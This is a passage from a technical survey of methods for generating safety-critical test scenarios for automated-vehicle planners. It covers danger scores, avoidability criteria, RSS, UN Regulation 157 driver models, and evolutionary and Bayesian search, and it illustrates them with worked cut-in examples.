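| Situation | Distance | TTC | Braking required |
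|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in at 16 m, 30 m/s behind 22 m/s | 16 m | 2 s | 2 m/s² |
| Overtaking a truck in the next lane, 1 m to the side | 1 m | none | 0 |
| Following a car, both at 30 m/s | 5 m | none | 0 |
| Rolling up to a stationary queue at 1 m/s | 2 m | 2 s | 0.25 m/s² |
| Approaching a stationary car at 30 m/s | 60 m | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² |

When danger is scored by smallest distance, the routine overtaking manoeuvre ranks as the most dangerous of the five and the approach to the stationary car as the least, even though the ego vehicle needs nearly all of its grip to stop for that car.

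TTC handles the overtaking correctly if the simulator checks whether the two paths meet. Some implementations measure TTC only along the road, so it falls to zero as two cars in separate lanes draw level. TTC is also 2 seconds for the cut-in, the queue and the stationary car, although the braking required differs between them. Neither measure detects tailgating. If the car ahead brakes hard from 30 m/s, a follower with equal brakes and a delay of 0.75 s needs a gap of 22.5 m, but the tailgating car has only 5 m. The braking required also ignores steering, so the stationary car scores 7.5 m/s² even if the next lane is empty and the ego vehicle can steer around it.

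A score can also make sure that the intended situation occurs. Hauer and colleagues do this for their ten-parameter lane-change scenario. Their search minimizes the score, so they add a large constant to it when a run fails a condition. The constant is largest if the ego vehicle never changes lanes, smaller if it changes lanes in the wrong place, and so on. Danger determines the ranking only among runs that meet every condition. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) splits the search in two because near-collisions are rare in a large scenario space. It first looks for scenarios with many conflicts of different kinds, then changes those conflicts to bring the vehicles closer to a collision.

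All of these scores still depend on what the planner did, because a careless planner can crash in an easy situation and a good one can make a very difficult situation look harmless.

### Danger as a shortage of room

*Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles* (Althoff and Lutz, 2018) proposed measuring how much room a situation leaves the ego vehicle. This room, called the *drivable area*, contains every place the ego vehicle can be at a given moment without having crashed or being bound to crash later.

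Suppose that, in a one-lane version of the cut-in, the ego vehicle can brake at up to 7 m/s² but cannot speed up or leave its lane. Two seconds after a cut-in at 16 m, it has travelled 46 m if it braked at once and about 59 m if it waited until the last possible moment. Every safe option leaves it somewhere in that 13 m strip. The strip shrinks to 8 m for a cut-in at 10 m and to 2.6 m for one at 4.6 m. At smaller gaps there is no strip, because even immediate full braking ends in a crash.

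The full calculation includes sideways movement. At each step, the program calculates which combinations of position and speed the ego vehicle can reach and removes those in which it would hit something. It stores the remaining combinations as convex shapes, which makes the removal easy because the overlap of two convex shapes is also convex. The developer can either give each of the other road users a single path or block every place it might reach, which leaves the ego vehicle less room.

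The developer then sets a target for the area at each time step, and the optimiser changes the starting positions and speeds to approach it. No formula gives the area as a function of these numbers, so Althoff and Lutz change them slightly, one at a time, and record how the area responds. Let **a** be the current areas, **a**_ref the targets, **B** the table of recorded responses, **W** the weights of the time steps and Δ**x** the changes to the starting values. The optimiser looks for the Δ**x** that minimises

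(**a** + **B**Δ**x** − **a**_ref)ᵀ **W** (**a** + **B**Δ**x** − **a**_ref),

while keeping all speeds within limits and the predicted areas positive. This is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem with efficient solvers. The prediction assumes that the area responds in a straight line, so a step can go too far and leave no drivable area. In that case the program takes the starting value with the most influence and repeatedly moves it halfway back until some area reappears.

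Althoff and Lutz tried this on three scenarios, each of which took between 0.4 and 35 seconds to optimise on a laptop processor. On a straight road with an obstacle, the optimiser raised the ego vehicle's starting speed from 20 to 44.8 m/s (161 km/h), which made a crash almost impossible to avoid. On a Munich street with a parked car ahead, it raised the speed from 14 to 17.9 m/s and moved the cars in the next lane closer together, leaving only one usable gap. On a rural road with 60 m of roadworks, it moved an oncoming truck into the narrow section, so the ego vehicle had to brake hard for the truck and then get through just before a second car arrived.

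In all three, the optimiser made the ego vehicle faster. A careful planner would not approach an obstacle at 161 km/h, so a crash at that speed is weak evidence against it. A developer can avoid this by fixing the starting speed, or by letting the planner drive for a while before the danger begins.

### A way out that somebody could find

In *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Klischat and Althoff extended the method to junctions and dense motorway traffic. Each simulated agent has an initial trajectory, and the search changes that trajectory's starting position, speed (by up to 3 m/s) and acceleration (by up to 5 m/s²). The target is now a fraction of the area that the ego vehicle would have without other traffic, so a road no longer counts as dangerous merely because it is narrow.

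The drivable area responds too irregularly to these changes for a straight-line approximation, so Klischat and Althoff use evolutionary algorithms, which improve a whole population of candidate scenarios at once. To save computation, the program discards starting positions from which an agent could never enter the drivable area, and it can discard more of them as the area shrinks. If two simulated agents collide, a repair step moves them to the nearest collision-free arrangement.

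With three other cars at a junction, the search had nine parameters and took 22 minutes. It found a scenario in which one car ignored the ego vehicle's right of way, so the ego vehicle had to brake hard or swerve right. A search with 13 other cars on a motorway had 39 parameters and took almost three and a half hours.

Because the method accepts only scenarios with some drivable area left, every scenario has at least one collision-free path. The paths don't depend on any particular planner, so developers can use the same scenarios to compare several planners. But the calculation covers only three seconds, and a crash may be unavoidable after that. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s, the whole road is blocked 80 m ahead, and the vehicle can brake at no more than 5 m/s², the limit that Klischat and Althoff use. After three seconds of full braking, it is still 12.5 m short of the blockage,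 so the scenario counts as solvable. But it is still moving at 15 m/s and needs another 22.5 m to stop, so it will crash.

The collision-free path may also require knowledge that no driver has, because the calculation uses the other cars' future trajectories, which the planner has to guess. The calculation also lets the ego vehicle respond immediately. Only a driver with no reaction time could avoid a crash in the cut-in at 4.6 m. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) therefore rates scenarios by both how narrow the escape path is and how quickly the ego vehicle must react.

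### Which cut-ins braking can save

With a reaction delay τ and a braking limit *b*, the smallest gap at which braking alone prevents the crash is

*s*_min = Δ*v* τ + Δ*v*²/(2*b*).

In the 16 m cut-in, a delay of 0.75 s shrinks the gap to 10 m and raises the braking required from 2 to 3.2 m/s². With maximum braking of 7 m/s², *s*_min is 6 + 4.6 = 10.6 m. By this standard, the slow planner from the first cut-in example is at fault for its crashes at gaps between 10.6 and 16 m, but not for those below 10.6 m. On a wet road where maximum braking is only 5 m/s², *s*_min rises to 12.4 m.

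The gap needed to avoid a crash is also smaller if the ego vehicle was driving more slowly. At 26 m/s, the closing speed is 4 m/s and a gap of 4.1 m is enough. A careful driver passing a line of much slower cars might well have slowed down before anybody pulled out. A scenario that always starts at the moment of the cut-in, with the ego vehicle at 30 m/s, cannot test whether the driver would have done so.

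Simple rules for sorting crashes can classify unavoidable ones as avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) checks the last two seconds before impact. It calls a crash avoidable if, at any sampled instant, the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side, or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop at 6.5 m/s² plus a margin of 1.5 m. At 30 m/s, the second condition requires about 71 m of clear road. But when a vehicle cuts in 2 m ahead and the crash follows within a quarter of a second, the ego vehicle's lane was clear for most of the two-second window. If "clear road" means the ego vehicle's own lane, the rule classifies this unavoidable crash as avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* presents the check only as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

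### Blame and the RSS distance rule

Who caused a crash is a separate matter from whether the ego vehicle could have prevented it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is an attempt to define blame mathematically. Its best-known rule gives the distance that a following car must keep:

*d*_min = *v*_r ρ + ½ *a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max),

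or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rule assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at *b*_max. The rear car may still accelerate at *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes at *b*_min or harder.

With ρ = 0.75 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*_min = 5 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s², the required distance for the speeds in the cut-in is 92 m. The other driver made the distance unsafe by moving over at 16 m, so under RSS that driver is responsible for the danger. The ego vehicle must respond properly by braking at *b*_min or harder once the response time has passed.

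Suppose it does exactly that after a cut-in at 12 m, holding its speed for 0.75 s and then braking at 5 m/s². It hits the other car at a closing speed of 2 m/s and is not to blame under RSS, but braking at 7 m/s² would have prevented the crash. A developer who discards every crash for which the other driver is to blame would discard this one and miss that the planner brakes too gently.

A rule like this can also supply a danger score. Hauer and colleagues subtract the required safe distance from the actual distance and take the smallest value during the run. This corrects the main fault of using distance alone, which is that 5 m may be plenty in a traffic jam but far too little at 30 m/s. If the lowest score in a complete search is positive, the ego vehicle always kept its safe distance. In a cut-in, however, the score is already 16 − 92 = −76 m when the other car enters the lane, before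 the planner can respond. Scoring should therefore start only once the planner has had time to respond, or the score will mostly measure the other driver's behaviour.

### Avoidable with different settings

*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines a crash as avoidable if the same planner, with different settings, gets through the same scenario safely. This definition doesn't use a model of a driver. In the paper's planner, the settings are weights that determine how strongly it penalises things such as hard acceleration or dangerous situations.

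They compared two ways of searching. The sequential search finds a crash first and then looks for settings that prevent it. The combined search looks for both at once, and it found more avoidable crashes, including in cases where the sequential search found none. The cut-in illustrates why, since a search for the worst crash ends at a gap of 2 m, where no settings can prevent it. The combined search favors gaps near 12 m, where harder braking can prevent the crash.

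The definition is practical for a company that can change its own planner. But Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, object that it assumes a sound planner with poor settings. If the planner's logic is wrong, or the software fails to detect the other car, there may be no settings that prevent the crash. The method then classifies a crash caused by a serious fault as unavoidable, which leads to a false acceptance. It can also wrongly classify a crash as avoidable, because the settings that prevent it may make the vehicle brake constantly in ordinary traffic. A testbench by Wang (2023) also pairs each crash with a collision-free remedy.

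### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators need a standard that does not depend on one company's planner. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020), covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems. Where no more specific rule applies, the 2021 text (Lexploria) requires these systems to minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Its specific rule for cut-ins applies only if the car cutting in is slower, holds its speed, and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 s.

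*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the two driver models that the current regulation offers as guidance. The first responds to a cut-in as follows.

1. It ignores the other car until that car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to begin braking.
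3. It brakes only if the TTC along the road is below 2 s.
4. Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 s and stays there.

According to Tran and colleagues, the 0.4 s figure comes from experiments with people, and police and courts in Japan use the 0.75 s figure. The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² in an emergency.

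In the first model, the gap at which a crash counts as avoidable depends on how fast the other car moves sideways. If lanes are 3.5 m wide and the car is 1.8 m wide, the car reaches the lane marking when its centre is 0.85 m from the centre of its lane. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, 0.475 s of the model's 1.15 s delay has already passed by then.

| Driver | Smallest gap at which the driver avoids the crash |
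|---|---|
| No delay, 7 m/s² | 4.6 m |
| 0.75 s delay, 7 m/s² | 10.6 m |
| Regulation 157, first model, car moving sideways at 1 m/s | 11.9 m |
| Regulation 157, first model, car moving sideways at 2 m/s | 13.8 m |

A crash at 12 m therefore counts against the planner if the other car drifts over slowly, but not if it moves over quickly.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a large American driving study, in which a slower car cut in and the driver braked in time. They removed the driver's reaction from the recording and let each model respond instead. If the driver had not reacted at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash, so only those 24 could show whether a model prevents crashes.

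The first model crashed in three of the events. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, and its median delay relative to the human was 0.5 s. In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly. The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes, but it usually braked earlier than the human driver, by more than two seconds in five events. Once it braked for a car still two lanes away.

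The sample is small. It contains almost only near-crashes that drivers resolved by braking, so it doesn't show what an average driver would have done. But these were ordinary people, two thirds of them under 35, and a model of a careful driver should do at least as well. A benchmark driver that reacts too late leads to false acceptances, where planners are excused for crashes that people avoid, while one that reacts to every small movement makes planners fail tests that a careful person would also fail.

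Even an imperfect benchmark can help sort scenarios. Tran and colleagues applied the first model's delays and braking to oncoming cars that make a U-turn or swerve round an obstacle. With the ego vehicle at 20 km/h and the turning car at 10 km/h, the model crashes if the turn begins 15 m away but stops in time if it begins 16 m away. They then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and six neural-network systems in scenarios where the model only just avoids a crash. The systems crashed in 176 of 426 runs. For each scenario, at least one system avoided a crash, so none of the scenarios was impossible.

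### How many found crashes are the planner's fault

Li and colleagues argue that most search methods never make this check. In one study they cite, random starting positions and constant-velocity agents produced 1,109 crashes, all caused by the other vehicles. For the search tool AV-Fuzzer, whose agents react to the ego vehicle, a manual review found the other vehicles at fault in 151 of 192 crashes. For DriveFuzz, the figure was 10 of 31. The ego vehicle might still have been able to avoid some of these crashes, but the figures show that a raw crash count can be nearly worthless.

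As a remedy, Li and colleagues use short scenarios in which the ego vehicle must give way, and calculate the hardest case it can still pass. The ego vehicle approaches a junction, another car approaches on the priority road at the speed limit, and a third car stands still beyond the junction. They use the ego vehicle's acceleration and braking to work out how far away the other two cars must be for it to cross safely. If either is closer, the ego vehicle has to wait.

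They used this to test four conventional driving systems (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) and four based on neural networks (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive), at junctions, merges and lane changes. The most common failure was setting off with too little room. At junctions with yield signs, Transfuser did so in 71.5% of its test cases. Waiting would have been safe, so these are faults in the driving systems. The percentage depends on how many difficult cases the testers chose, so it is not a direct estimate of how often this would happen in real traffic.

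The tests also checked whether a system that passes a hard case passes easier ones. All four neural-network systems and Apollo, five of the eight systems tested, sometimes failed an easier case, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3% in the affected scenario types. The other three are not necessarily more consistent. Autoware, for example, never completed a lane change in these tests, so it had no successful lane changes to compare with easier cases. In another test, LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a car 35 m from the merge point, but waited when the testers added a second car behind the first, at 45 m, even though the second car should have made no difference.

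The last check was whether a system repeats the same manoeuvre when a test starts halfway through it. All eight systems failed this for acceleration, and all but LGSVL failed it for braking. Carla crossed a junction safely starting at 5 m/s. When the testers restarted it 2.7 m further on, with every vehicle at the position and speed it had reached in the successful run, it accelerated more gently and crashed. When Apollo started braking at 27.5 m/s, it needed 26 m more to stop than it did from the same speed partway through braking from 30 m/s.

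Part of that difference may come from the way the test restarts. At 27.5 m/s, 26 m is about one second of driving. If the restart restores only position and speed, a vehicle that was already braking has to decide to brake and build up brake pressure again. Either way, a developer cannot assume that one successful run covers all the situations the vehicle passed through.

Li and colleagues would also exclude agents that break traffic rules without warning, such as a car that runs a stop sign. That seems too strict, because real drivers do run stop signs, and the ego vehicle can often still brake. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes a test programme built around conflicts that other road users start. Klischat and Althoff likewise argue for including their junction scenario, because the passengers need protection even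 though the other driver would be to blame.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Some unavoidable crashes still belong in the test, because a good planner can make them less severe. Suppose the car ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary car 50 m in front of the ego vehicle, which is travelling at 30 m/s and has no free lane. Braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.75 s cannot prevent the crash, but it reduces the impact speed to 22.7 m/s. With a delay of 1.5 s, the impact speed is 28.8 m/s. The ego vehicle hits with 57% of its original kinetic energy in the first case and 92% in the second, a difference that could decide whether people survive.

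A simple pass or fail would miss this difference, since both planners crash. Scoring by impact speed alone would also be a poor choice, because it would steer the search toward the most violent crash it can construct. A more useful score is the planner's impact speed minus that of a reference driver in the same scenario. For the stationary car, the slower planner's impact speed is 6.1 m/s higher than the reference driver's. In the cut-in at 2 m, every planner hits the other car at 8 m/s, so the score is zero and the search is not rewarded for finding such unavoidable crashes.

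This score also leads the search back to avoidable crashes. If the stationary car is 87 m away, the reference driver just stops in time, while the slower planner hits it at 17.7 m/s. This difference in impact speed is almost three times as large as at 50 m.

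## Searching over a few parameters with evolutionary and Bayesian methods

The first cut-in search varied only one number, the gap. If the other car's speed can vary too, each scenario is a list of two numbers, such as (50 m, 24 m/s), and an algorithm can search such lists without any model of driving. A list can also contain manoeuvres. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, every simulated car has two entries for each second: a speed, and an instruction to go straight, move one lane left or move one lane right. Two cars and 20 seconds therefore make 80 entries.

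The number of parameters largely determines which algorithm is usable. With one or two parameters, a developer can test a grid, and the limit for this is about four. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, divided four parameters into steps and got 60,480 concrete scenarios. At 20 seconds each, these would take one computer two weeks to run. *Bayesian optimisation* uses a statistical model to choose each run and, as a rule of thumb, suits up to about twenty numerical parameters. *Evolutionary algorithms* usually need more runs, but they can handle more parameters and mixtures of numbers and manoeuvres. Klischat and Althoff used them for the 39 parameters of their motorway search.

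Even the choice of starting positions can create a huge search space. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts 372 possible starting positions on one map of the open-source simulator CARLA. An ego vehicle and five other cars can occupy them in about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ways.

### A genetic algorithm by hand

A genetic algorithm, the most common evolutionary method, keeps a *population* of scenarios and updates it in rounds called *generations*. In each generation, it *selects* dangerous scenarios as parents, mixes their parameter values to create new scenarios (*crossover*) and changes a few values at random (*mutation*). It then simulates the new scenarios and keeps the most dangerous of the old and new ones as the next population.

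An evolutionary search can test the slow planner from the first cut-in example, which reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s². The ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s, and the search sets the gap and the other car's speed. At a closing speed of Δ*v*, the ego vehicle uses up Δ*v* + Δ*v*²/8 metres of the gap before the speeds match. The population holds four scenarios, and each generation adds two.

| Run | Origin | Gap | Other car's speed | Smallest distance |
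|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 120 m | 16 m/s | 81.5 m |
| 2 | Random | 70 m | 26 m/s | 64 m |
| 3 | Random | 50 m | 24 m/s | 39.5 m |
| 4 | Random | 90 m | 18 m/s | 60 m |
| 5 | Gap from run 3, speed from run 4 | 50 m | 18 m/s | 20 m |
| 6 | Gap from run 4, speed from run 3, then gap mutated from 90 m | 40 m | 24 m/s | 29.5 m |
| 7 | Gap from run 6, speed from run 5, then gap mutated from 40 m | 28 m | 18 m/s | Crash at 4 m/s |
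| 8 | Gap from run 5, speed from run 6 | 50 m | 24 m/s | 39.5 m |

Runs 3 and 4 are the most dangerous of the random scenarios, so they become the first parents. Swapping their speeds puts the slower car at the shorter gap and halves the smallest distance. Runs 1 and 2 then drop out of the population, and runs 5 and 6 become the next parents. A random mutation of the gap then produces a crash. The crash is avoidable, because the reference driver from the previous section, with a delay of 0.75 s and braking of 7 m/s², needs only 19.3 m at this closing speed.

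Zhou's genetic algorithm avoids wasting time on repeated simulations. When a scenario duplicates an earlier one, as run 8 duplicates run 3, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest untested scenario.

Crossover works well here because a short gap and a slow car are each dangerous on their own. When danger depends on timing, as when two cars block both lanes at the same moment, crossover often separates parameter values that are dangerous only in combination.

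### Several goals at once

If this search continued, it would move towards the shortest gap and the slowest car, where nobody could avoid the crash. A developer could add a second goal of giving the reference driver as much room to spare as possible. Combining the two goals into one score would mean deciding how many metres of room are worth one metre per second of impact speed.

NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that optimizes several goals at once, avoids that decision. One scenario *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The algorithm gives the first rank to scenarios that no other scenario dominates. It then sets those aside, gives the second rank to scenarios that none of the remaining ones dominate, and so on. Here are five cut-ins that all make the slow planner crash.

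| Gap | Other car's speed | Planner's impact speed | Reference driver's room to spare | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 m | 16 m/s | 6.0 m/s | 9.5 m | 1 |
| 20 m | 18 m/s | 8.9 m/s | 0.7 m | 1 |
| 28 m | 18 m/s | 4.0 m/s | 8.7 m | 2 |
| 12 m | 22 m/s | 5.7 m/s | 1.4 m | 2 |
| 2 m | 22 m/s | 8.0 m/s | −8.6 m | 2 |

Suppose the next population has room for four scenarios. Both scenarios of the first rank are kept, which leaves two places for three scenarios of equal rank. NSGA-II picks the ones with the largest *crowding distance*, a measure of how far a scenario's results lie from those of its neighbours. It always treats the two ends of a rank as uncrowded, so the 28 m and 2 m cut-ins survive and the 12 m cut-in is dropped.

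This keeps the population varied, but it also keeps the 2 m cut-in, where the crash is unavoidable, because that scenario has an extreme score on one goal. If a developer wants no unavoidable crashes, a fixed limit on the gap works better than a second goal.

### How three search tools move the other vehicles

AV-Fuzzer, a search tool from 2020, has served as the baseline for much later work. It varies whether two cars near the ego vehicle on a straight road accelerate, slow down, keep their lane or change lanes. Crossover swaps whole cars between scenarios. When a scenario looks promising, AV-Fuzzer pauses the main search and tries many small changes to it. When the scenarios in the population become too similar, it restarts from random ones.

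In *SCENORITA*, Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) reran a repaired version of AV-Fuzzer on Baidu's driving system Apollo. In one 12-hour experiment, 190 of 570 scenarios ended in a collision. Another car hit the ego vehicle from behind in 69 of these and changed lanes recklessly in the other 121. Huai and colleagues blamed none of the 190 on the ego vehicle. This finding is harsher on AV-Fuzzer than the manual review that Li and colleagues cite, which found that up to 41 of 192 crashes could be the ego vehicle's fault. Li and colleagues also describe AV-Fuzzer's cars as reacting to the ego vehicle, but any such reaction seems weak given the 69 rear-end collisions.

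Huai and colleagues' tool, scenoRITA, describes each road user by attributes such as start, destination, speed, size and type. Crossover mixes the attributes of two road users in the same scenario, which can create new ones. If the mix contains an impossible value, such as a pedestrian moving at 50 km/h, the program replaces it with a random valid one. Each scenario has 10 to 30 road users, which follow the shortest route along the lanes. The program computes their positions without regard to the ego vehicle, so they never brake for it.

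The tool uses NSGA-II with five goals: to make the ego vehicle come close to others, exceed the speed limit, straddle two lanes for too long, accelerate hard and brake hard. In 20 experiments of 12 hours each, it found 1,146 distinct violations, of which only 62 were collisions and almost half were slow lane changes.

On the one map where both tools ran, scenoRITA found 431 distinct violations and AV-Fuzzer found 7. Much of that difference arises because scenoRITA ran tests faster, using a lighter simulator and covering about nine times as many scenarios. It found about sixty times as many violations in total, but about seven times as many per scenario. AV-Fuzzer also didn't search for speeding or harsh braking.

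scenoRITA ignores every collision in which the other vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind or is on a lane marking at the time. The filter removes many crashes that say nothing about the planner, but it also removes some that do. In the cut-in at 12 m, the slow planner hits the other car about 1.6 seconds after that car first crosses the marking. If the car is 1.8 m wide and moves sideways at 0.7 m/s, it needs 2.6 seconds to clear the marking, so scenoRITA would dismiss a crash that the reference driver avoids.

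One collision that passed the filter shows a clear fault in Apollo. Apollo was driving at 8.3 m/s, 7 m behind a vehicle travelling at 3.3 m/s in the same lane. Its software predicted that the slower vehicle would leave the road, so Apollo kept its speed and hit it. Huai and colleagues give the braking needed as 4.92 m/s², which would bring Apollo to a complete stop within 7 m. Because the vehicle ahead kept moving, about 1.8 m/s² would have been enough.

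Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti argue in *PAFOT* (2024) that tools such as AV-Fuzzer spend much of their time just bringing the other cars close to the ego vehicle. PAFOT places the ego vehicle in the middle of a nine-cell grid. Each instruction names one of the eight outer cells and a speed, and a controller steers the other car to the centre of that cell. The other cars can only move to an adjacent cell, so they can't jump past or drive through the ego vehicle. The score combines the TTC, two distance measures and the time until a crash.

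In ten repeats with two other cars, PAFOT produced collisions in 3,981 of 4,945 scenarios, compared with 2,438 of 4,327 for AV-Fuzzer and 997 of 4,000 for random manoeuvres. However, PAFOT's grid makes crashes likely. Each cell is as long as the ego vehicle, so a car of the same length at the centre of the cell ahead would touch the ego vehicle's bumper. The ego vehicle was also driven by CARLA's built-in traffic controller, which is much simpler than a commercial planner.

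| Tool | How the other vehicles move | Crashes blamed on the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | Carry out a list of manoeuvres | None of 190 in one count, at most 41 of 192 in another |
| scenoRITA | Follow precomputed routes along the lanes | All 62, after the filter |
| PAFOT | Steer towards a cell that travels with the ego vehicle | No figure given |

PAFOT's cars respond to the ego vehicle only by staying next to it. None of the three tools makes the other drivers try to avoid a crash, so a developer has to check afterwards who could have prevented it.

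### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses all earlier results to predict the danger of scenarios it has not yet run, whereas a genetic algorithm uses them only to pick parents for new scenarios. This makes Bayesian optimisation attractive when each run is slow. Mondelli and colleagues used it for their guided search.

The prediction usually comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every untested scenario an expected score and an uncertainty. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. For two gaps *x* and *x*′, the assumed covariance is

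*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where *s* is the typical spread of the scores and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Let **y** hold the scores so far, **K** the covariances between the tested gaps and **k** those between the tested gaps and a new gap *x*. With a prior average score of *m*, the prediction for *x* is

μ(*x*) = *m* + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**y** − *m*), σ²(*x*) = *s*² − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**.

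The algorithm then runs the scenario with the highest *upper confidence bound*, μ + κσ. The bound can be high because the model predicts danger or because its prediction is very uncertain, and a larger κ gives more weight to the uncertainty.

Suppose the slow planner has a second fault. When a car travelling at 22 m/s cuts in at a gap between 30 and 34 m, the planner hesitates between braking and changing lanes and does neither. The search covers gaps from 20 to 50 m. The danger score is minus the smallest distance, so a crash scores 0. The first two runs, at the ends of the range, score −4 at 20 m and −34 at 50 m. With *m* = −20, *s* = 20, ℓ = 10 m and κ = 2, the model gives these predictions:

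| Gap | Expected score μ | Uncertainty σ | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | −4.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 31 m | −13.5 | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| 35 m | −19.4 | 17.8 | 16.2 |

A search that always moves towards the best result so far would stay near 20 m. The upper confidence bound is highest at 31 m, so the method tests that gap next, and the ego vehicle crashes. After refitting with this third result, the bound is highest at 26 m. The planner brakes normally at that gap and stays 10 m clear, which shows the developer that the crash at 31 m is a separate problem from the danger at short gaps.

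The result depends heavily on the length scale. With ℓ = 30 m, the two end points strongly constrain the model's predictions between them. The bound at 31 m drops to −8, below the −4 already measured at 20 m, so the search stays at the short end and misses the fault for now. Programs normally estimate ℓ from the data, but two or three runs give little information about it. Narrow faults are also hard to find because a smooth model cannot predict a sudden switch in the planner's behaviour.

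The method also slows down as runs accumulate, because the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs. Ten times as many runs make each refit about a thousand times slower. With many parameters, almost every untested scenario is far from all the tested ones, so the model's predictions are uncertain nearly everywhere and give little guidance.

A developer can also use the same kind of model to find where a planner starts to fail. Zhou describes how Batsch and colleagues used Gaussian processes to locate the boundary between crashing and not crashing. That boundary is more useful than the single worst crash to a developer who wants to know how large a gap the planner needs.

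### A cheap copy of the vehicle under test

A search can also save time by simplifying the ego vehicle. *A Search-Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Humeniuk, 2021) does this in a tool named AmbieGen. One of the tool's tasks is to design a road that makes a lane-keeping car leave its lane. A neural network drives the car from camera images, and one full simulation can take several minutes. At three minutes each, only 40 simulations would fit in two hours.

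AmbieGen therefore scores each candidate road with a simplified model of the car, without running a simulator. It uses NSGA-II with two goals, a large deviation from the expected behaviour and a large difference from a reference test. The full simulation then shows whether the real driving software fails on the selected roads. AmbieGen found about 14 failures in two hours and 40 in five hours. With either one goal or two, the genetic algorithm beat random search. The second goal did not make the best tests more dangerous, but it produced more distinct ones in the same time.

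The confirmation step prevents false alarms from the simplified model, but it cannot recover failures that never occur in that model. A simplified car may run wide on a sharp bend, as the real one does, but it will not react to a shadow that causes the neural network to make mistakes, so nothing guides the search toward a road with that shadow.

### Starting from crash records

Zhou took the parameter ranges from real accidents. Zhou chose rear-end crashes, the most common type among 143 recorded crashes between two passenger cars in China, and reconstructed their speeds, distances and braking. The ego vehicle, driven by Apollo, approaches a slower or braking car from behind. The car ahead does not react to the ego vehicle, which is reasonable here because few drivers react to a car behind them.

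The search uses *simulated annealing*, which changes one scenario at a time. At each step, it shifts a parameter by a random amount to reach a nearby untested scenario, and runs it. If the new scenario is more dangerous, the search accepts it and continues from there. If it is less dangerous, the search still accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where Δ is the increase in the smallest TTC and *T* is a "temperature" that falls over time. An increase of 0.5 s has a 61% chance of acceptance at *T* = 1 but less than 1% at *T* = 0.1. The search can therefore leave one cluster of crashes early on and look for others.

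With a budget of 11,000 runs per method, crashes made up 23.0% of the new method's scenarios, 13.5% of a genetic algorithm's and 4.4% of the random ones. The new method's lead is probably smaller than these shares suggest, because they are consistent with the published coverage rates only if the 23.0% is a share of about 8,100 scenarios, not 11,000. In that case, the new method found roughly 1,860 crash scenarios, compared with 1,480 for the genetic algorithm and 480 for random testing.

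Zhou also reports that the method covered 97% of crash scenarios, but that percentage counts only crash scenarios found by at least one of the compared methods. The random runs allow a better estimate of the total. If 4.37% of all 60,480 scenarios end in a crash, as in those runs, there are about 2,640 crash scenarios, and the new method found about 70% of them.

Some of these crashes were unavoidable. With the worst combination of parameters, the closing speed is 11 m/s and the distance is 13.5 m, but the reference driver needs 16.9 m to avoid a crash even if the car ahead doesn't brake. Taking the ranges from real accidents makes the starting situations plausible, but it also means that in some of them the driver can no longer avoid a crash.

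### Spreading the search out with particles

Liang and colleagues search for starting positions in dense traffic, with 20 other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Their tool, PtoP, first draws random candidate scenarios and picks the one that differs most from those it has already run. It then adjusts the positions of the five most dangerous road users, which it treats as *particles*.

The adjustment uses Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD). A small neural network *h*, trained on near misses from earlier runs, predicts the danger of a road user's position and heading relative to the ego vehicle. Each particle *x*ᵢ then moves in the direction

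φ(*x*ᵢ) = (1/*N*) Σⱼ [*k*(*x*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ) τ ∇*h*(*x*ⱼ) + β ∇ⱼ*k*(*x*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ)].

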